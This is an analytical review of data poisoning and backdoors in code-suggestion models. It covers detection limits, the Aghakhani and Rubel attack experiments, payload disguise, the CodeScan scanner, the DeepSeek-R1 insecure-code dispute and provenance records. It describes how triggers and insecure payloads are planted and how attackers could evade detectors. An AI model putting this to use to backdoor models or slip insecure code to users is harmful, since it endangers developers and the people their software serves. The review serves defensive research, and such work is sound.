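Suppose a builder trains a model on a corpus and checks whether it suggests the payload when the trigger is present. Let p₀ be the chance that it does if the corpus is clean, and p₁ the chance if the corpus is poisoned. Training and checking together make a detector for whole corpora, with recall p₁ and false positive rate p₀. The limit on detectors therefore applies to it:

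p₁ − p₀ ≤ TV(clean corpora, poisoned corpora).

If an attack raises the chance from 5 to 90 per cent, the distance between the two kinds of corpus is at least 0.85. If that distance were 0, the attack would have no effect on the model. The distance between single files can still be 0, because an exact copy adds one to the number of files with the payload. To use this detector, the builder has to know the trigger and have some idea of p₀.

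The numbers in the next table are invented. Of 10,000 ordinary files that use Requests, 200 contain `verify=False`, mostly in tests. An attacker adds 100 files that look like application code.

| | `verify=False` | Verification on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 180 | 1,820 |
| Applications | 20 natural + 100 planted | 7,980 |

The attack raises the share of applications containing the setting from 0.25 per cent (20 of 8,000) to 1.5 per cent (120 of 8,100). The share of all files with the setting rises only from 2 to 3 per cent, so the change is much clearer to someone who counts tests and applications separately. An honest programmer could have written any one of the 120 applications, but a builder who knew the usual rate would notice that it had risen sixfold.

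A model that only reproduced these proportions would still leave verification on in most applications, but real models can respond more strongly to a few files. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled their training set from 80,000 to 160,000 files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones. In their plainest attack, which writes the payload as ordinary code, the share of test prompts that produced at least one insecure suggestion among ten fell only from 41.9 to 36.3 per cent, averaged over four payloads. For `send_file()`, they also tried 240,000 files, which made the poison a third as common as in the smallest set, and the best result fell only from 80 to 77.5 per cent. An attack may therefore be easier to detect in the model than in the corpus.

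### Common payloads are easier to teach

Payloads that few honest programmers write may be harder to plant, even though an attacker might prefer them because the model would learn them mainly from the planted files. Aghakhani and colleagues had found their web-template payload only seven times in public code, and it was the hardest of the four to plant. Their attacks did best with `yaml.load()` and `send_file()`, which were far more common. Their explanation is that poisoned files have to change a model more to make it write something it has hardly ever seen.

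Four trials are weak support for this explanation. Aghakhani and colleagues counted natural copies of only three of the payloads, and even if rarity had no effect, the rarest of three would be the least successful a third of the time by chance. The trials also differed in how much secure code competed with the poison. If files were spread evenly across the collection, the 80,000 training files included about 440 that called the secure template function, 280 that called `yaml.safe_load()` and 30 that called `send_from_directory()`. In the `send_file()` trial, the 160 poisoned files would have outnumbered the secure ones by about five to one, but in the template trial, the secure files would have outnumbered the poisoned ones by nearly three to one. The template attack may have been difficult because the secure version was common, not because the insecure version was rare.

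In a later experiment, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024, *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*) disguised the payload. They used a licence comment as the trigger and, in each poisoned sample, changed one word of the comment and one word of the payload according to a fixed rule. The model learned the rule, so when given the real comment it could produce the real payload, which never appeared in full in the poisoned samples. The table shows the share of suggestions that contained the payload when the trigger was present, for models of three sizes.

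| Payload | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_file()` | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| ECB mode | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| `yaml.load()` | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Disabled certificate verification | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Unsafe web template | 1% | 1% | 0% |

A sixth payload, a low iteration count for hashing passwords, also failed. Rubel and colleagues attribute this to the numbers in the payload, which were hard to disguise. They attribute the poor results for certificates and templates to payloads that are "rare code for common programming tasks". That explanation involves both the rarity of the payload and the abundance of secure code, and neither experiment separates their effects.

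The three payloads that both teams tested rank in the same order as their natural counts in each team's results. This agreement makes the ranking more reliable, but it adds little evidence about other payloads, and both teams used CodeGen models. Rarity can't be the only factor, since ECB did well in the middle-sized model and badly in the largest. The certificate payload was `ssl._create_unverified_context`, which comes from a different library than `verify=False`, so its poor result does not show how hard `verify=False` would be to plant.

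If the pattern holds, attackers face a tradeoff in choosing a payload. A rare payload is hard to teach a model and easy to find in a corpus. A common one is easier to teach and can hide among natural copies, but the attack gains less because a clean model may already suggest it. The tradeoff doesn't apply to triggers, since an invented trigger phrase can be easy to teach.

Disguising the payload has drawbacks too. Semgrep flagged none of the disguised ECB or certificate samples, but the spectral method, which had done badly in earlier tests, found 80 per cent of the poison when the defender discarded about 3 per cent of the training data. The poison consisted of many near-copies of 40 original files with odd words inserted, which may have made it stand out. When Rubel and colleagues made the samples more varied, most of the attacks became less effective, especially those on `yaml.load()`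 and certificates. The varied samples also combined unrelated functions in one file, which could partly explain the drop.

### How much of the change a tester would see

General tests of quality are unlikely to reveal the change, because they average over so much code that a change in one kind of call has little effect on the score. Aghakhani and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts code better, on 10,000 Python files. After one pass through the training data, perplexity was 4.21 for the clean model and between 4.15 and 4.23 for the poisoned ones.

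An attacker can also limit the change to prompts that contain a trigger. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, the trigger was a formatting style, and one poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9 per cent of prompts in that style. For other prompts the rate was 5.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for the original model. A tester who knew the style would need only a few answers to notice the problem. A tester who didn't know it would need access to the original model and about 1,200 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

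Someone who can inspect a model's internals can also look for signs of poisoning there. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which poisoned code models had identifiable patterns in the numbers they used to represent context. Such patterns may reveal that a model has changed, but finding the files responsible is harder, as the failed detectors in Improta's tests showed.

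### CodeScan

Yan and colleagues developed a scanner, CodeScan, that looks for a payload without knowing the trigger or seeing the inside of the model. The defender has to decide which weakness to look for. CodeScan then works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts in which a programmer is about to write the relevant code, such as a web request.
2. Add the same token to the end of each prompt and let the model write up to 60 more. Repeat this for each token in a vocabulary. If the added token is the first one in the payload, a poisoned model will tend to write the rest, even without the trigger.
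3. Group the completions by structure, line by line, after replacing names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Keep a group if it clearly dominates, for example if it has more than five completions and at least twice as many as the next largest.
4. Reconstruct the typical code in each remaining group by choosing the most common version of each argument. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini in these experiments, whether that code has the chosen weakness. If it does, report the model as poisoned.

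The grouping is necessary because a poisoned model may write the same payload with different file or variable names. Clean models also repeat themselves, so the final check is needed too. For example, if the added token is `month`, many completions may list the months of the year. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, treats nearly identical wording as evidence of an attack and flagged about 70 per cent of the clean models.

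Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters (84 poisoned and 27 clean), and the other six were larger and all poisoned. CodeScan found the right payload in 81 of the 84 smaller poisoned models and in all six larger ones. The table gives the results for the smaller models, and its last column shows the results when the language model examined all the completions without the grouping step.

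| Weakness | F1 score | Clean models flagged | Clean models flagged without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe web template | 0.97 | 0% | 0% |
| Disabled certificate verification | 1.00 | 11% | 22% |
| Server open to all networks | 0.98 | 11% | 11% |

The F1 scores average 0.98, but the false alarm rates come from very few models. There were 27 clean models, probably nine for each weakness, so 11 per cent would be one model and 22 per cent would be two. That fits the paper's report that CodeScan raised two false alarms in total on clean models. For certificates, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 2 to 44 per cent with grouping and from 6 to 55 per cent without it, so there is no real evidence that grouping reduces false alarms there. Grouping does save time, as an average scan took about an hour with it and three hours without.

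Base rates matter when scanning models as well as files. About three-quarters of the 7-billion-parameter models in this test were poisoned. If only one model in 100 were poisoned and CodeScan wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the clean ones, it would flag about 11 clean models for each poisoned one. A person could then examine the reconstructed payloads, which would be much less work than reading thousands of training files.

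Yan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade CodeScan by planting less poison. Using the template payload in one model, they varied the poisoned share from under 0.2 to 5 per cent. CodeScan recovered the payload at every rate that made the attack effective, and even when the attack rarely worked. This supports the argument that a successful attack leaves detectable evidence. However, they added the poison during fine-tuning, and even their lowest rate was about 600 times the share (one in 350,000) that 250 files would make up in the smallest training version of The Stack v2.

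Using several payloads at once worked slightly better for the attacker. Yan and colleagues trained a model on three ways of writing the same weakness, all with the same trigger. CodeScan found two and missed the third, possibly because the model rarely produced it even with the trigger.

### When clean models write insecure code

CodeScan assumes that a clean model will write secure code in response to its prompts. Yan and colleagues chose the prompts with this in mind, but the assumption still failed for one of the three weaknesses they studied. Clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`, which makes a server accept connections from any network the computer is on. This counts as a weakness under security rules because it may expose the server to strangers, but it is common in tutorials and ordinary programs.

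They dealt with the problem by telling the language model to ignore that exact pattern, which was reasonable because they knew the payload in their experiment was something else. A real defender would not know the payload, and an attacker who chose `s.bind("", 0)` would benefit from the exception. The natural copies that make a planted file hard to identify can therefore make a poisoned model hard to identify too.

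Insecure code should cause CodeScan less trouble when clean models rarely produce it. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the clean model gave ECB a probability of about 8 per cent. At that rate, one or two completions out of 20 would use ECB, and CodeScan's majority vote would normally discard them. `send_file()` is a harder case because it is more common in public code than its secure alternative. In a further test, CodeScan detected all three models that Yan and colleagues had poisoned with this payload, but how often it flagged clean models for the same payload was not reported.

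CodeScan therefore detects a strong preference for insecure code. To attribute the preference to poisoning, the defender also needs to know what a similar model would write after training on clean data.

### DeepSeek-R1

A dispute over code from DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how important that baseline is. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the model's rate of insecure code rose from a baseline of 19 per cent to 27.2 per cent when its instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, which are also politically sensitive subjects in China, made the code significantly less secure too.

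CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the instructions and collected five answers to each combination. A language model graded every answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This grader was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person also graded.

If each rate comes from 250 answers, the Tibet result is 68 vulnerable answers against 47 or 48. Chance would produce a gap that large in about 3 per cent of comparisons, so a few of the 120 versions would probably differ that much from the baseline by chance. The similar results for several sensitive topics are stronger evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

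An independent attempt to reproduce the effect failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes trying two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each, and finding that neither trigger made a noticeable difference. There was still no noticeable difference when yes-or-no questions about specific weaknesses replaced the grades, or when a static analyser checked answers to 282 prompts from an existing security test. The post warns that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter, and that the people repeating the work had no background in security.

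In the first of these tests, about 85 per cent of the answers were vulnerable even without a trigger. A commenter suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grader too strict, but agreed that the code was insecure after reading some of the answers.

With a baseline that high, the test could easily have missed the effect. In CrowdStrike's figures, mentioning Tibet multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by about 1.6. The same increase would raise a baseline of 85 per cent to only 90 per cent. With 100 answers for each condition, the test would have had roughly a one in five chance of detecting that difference. This may not explain why the static analyser also found no effect.

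A high baseline also does not show why a model writes insecure code. DeepSeek-R1 could have learned to do so from honest programmers' code or from planted files, and hard tasks or strict grading would raise the measured rate in either case. The gap between 19 and 85 per cent for the same model shows how much the tasks and grading can matter. A scanner built on the assumption that models write secure code by default might flag such a model whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

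Comparing answers with and without a trigger removes some of these problems, because the tasks and the grader stay the same. But it shows only that the trigger has an effect. CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to explain the effect, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that political training might have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected its code, as in emergent misalignment. To test for poisoning, researchers would need a version of the model trained without the suspected files, which nobody outside DeepSeek is likely to have.

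### Author, date and account records

Records of who published a file, and when, can help where the code itself doesn't. They are most useful once the defender has a payload to search for, which might come from CodeScan or from a user's report of a bad suggestion. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which starts from such reports and works back to the training examples that planted the backdoor. But if honest programmers had written the same payload, their files could have contributed to the suggestion too. The defender would then have a shorter list of files, but would still have to work out which ones an attacker had planted.

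Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of planted files and 10 per cent of natural files containing the payload come from new accounts. Learning that a matching file comes from a new account then multiplies its odds of being poisoned by nine. With 160 planted copies of `send_file()` and 504 natural ones, the chance that the file is poisoned rises from 24 to 74 per cent. With 50,400 natural copies, it rises only from 0.3 to 2.8 per cent. Account records can therefore make poisoning the likely explanation when a file is already fairly suspicious, but not when the base rate is very low.

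How far a defender can trust a record depends on who controls it. An attacker can easily invent the author's name in a file, or the name and date on a Git commit. One attack by Aghakhani and colleagues used an author line naming a particular developer as the trigger and put it in every poisoned file, so a defender who trusted that line would blame the intended victim. The hosting service records when an account was created, which makes that date harder to forge, but an attacker can open an account years in advance or take over an old one.

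A genuine record can also implicate the wrong person. Rubel and colleagues describe an attacker who does minor maintenance on an open-source project and adds a harmless-looking comment that contains a trigger. Later, a trusted contributor opens the file and accepts the payload that a poisoned model suggests. Reviewers may check the change less carefully because they trust the contributor. The project's history would correctly list the contributor as the author of the insecure line, although the contributor meant no harm.

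Records may be more useful for grouping files than for judging them one by one, because many copies of a payload from a few accounts in one week are suspicious together. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the files over many accounts and months, though this takes more work. Honest copying can also produce groups that look suspicious, for instance when a popular tutorial leads hundreds of beginners to publish the same insecure code within a few weeks.

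No published study appears to have measured how well author, date and account records separate planted code from ordinary code. A fair test would compare planted and ordinary files with the same payload, and let the attackers buy old accounts, copy real project histories and spread their files over time. A test in which attackers used only new accounts would overstate how reliable these records are.
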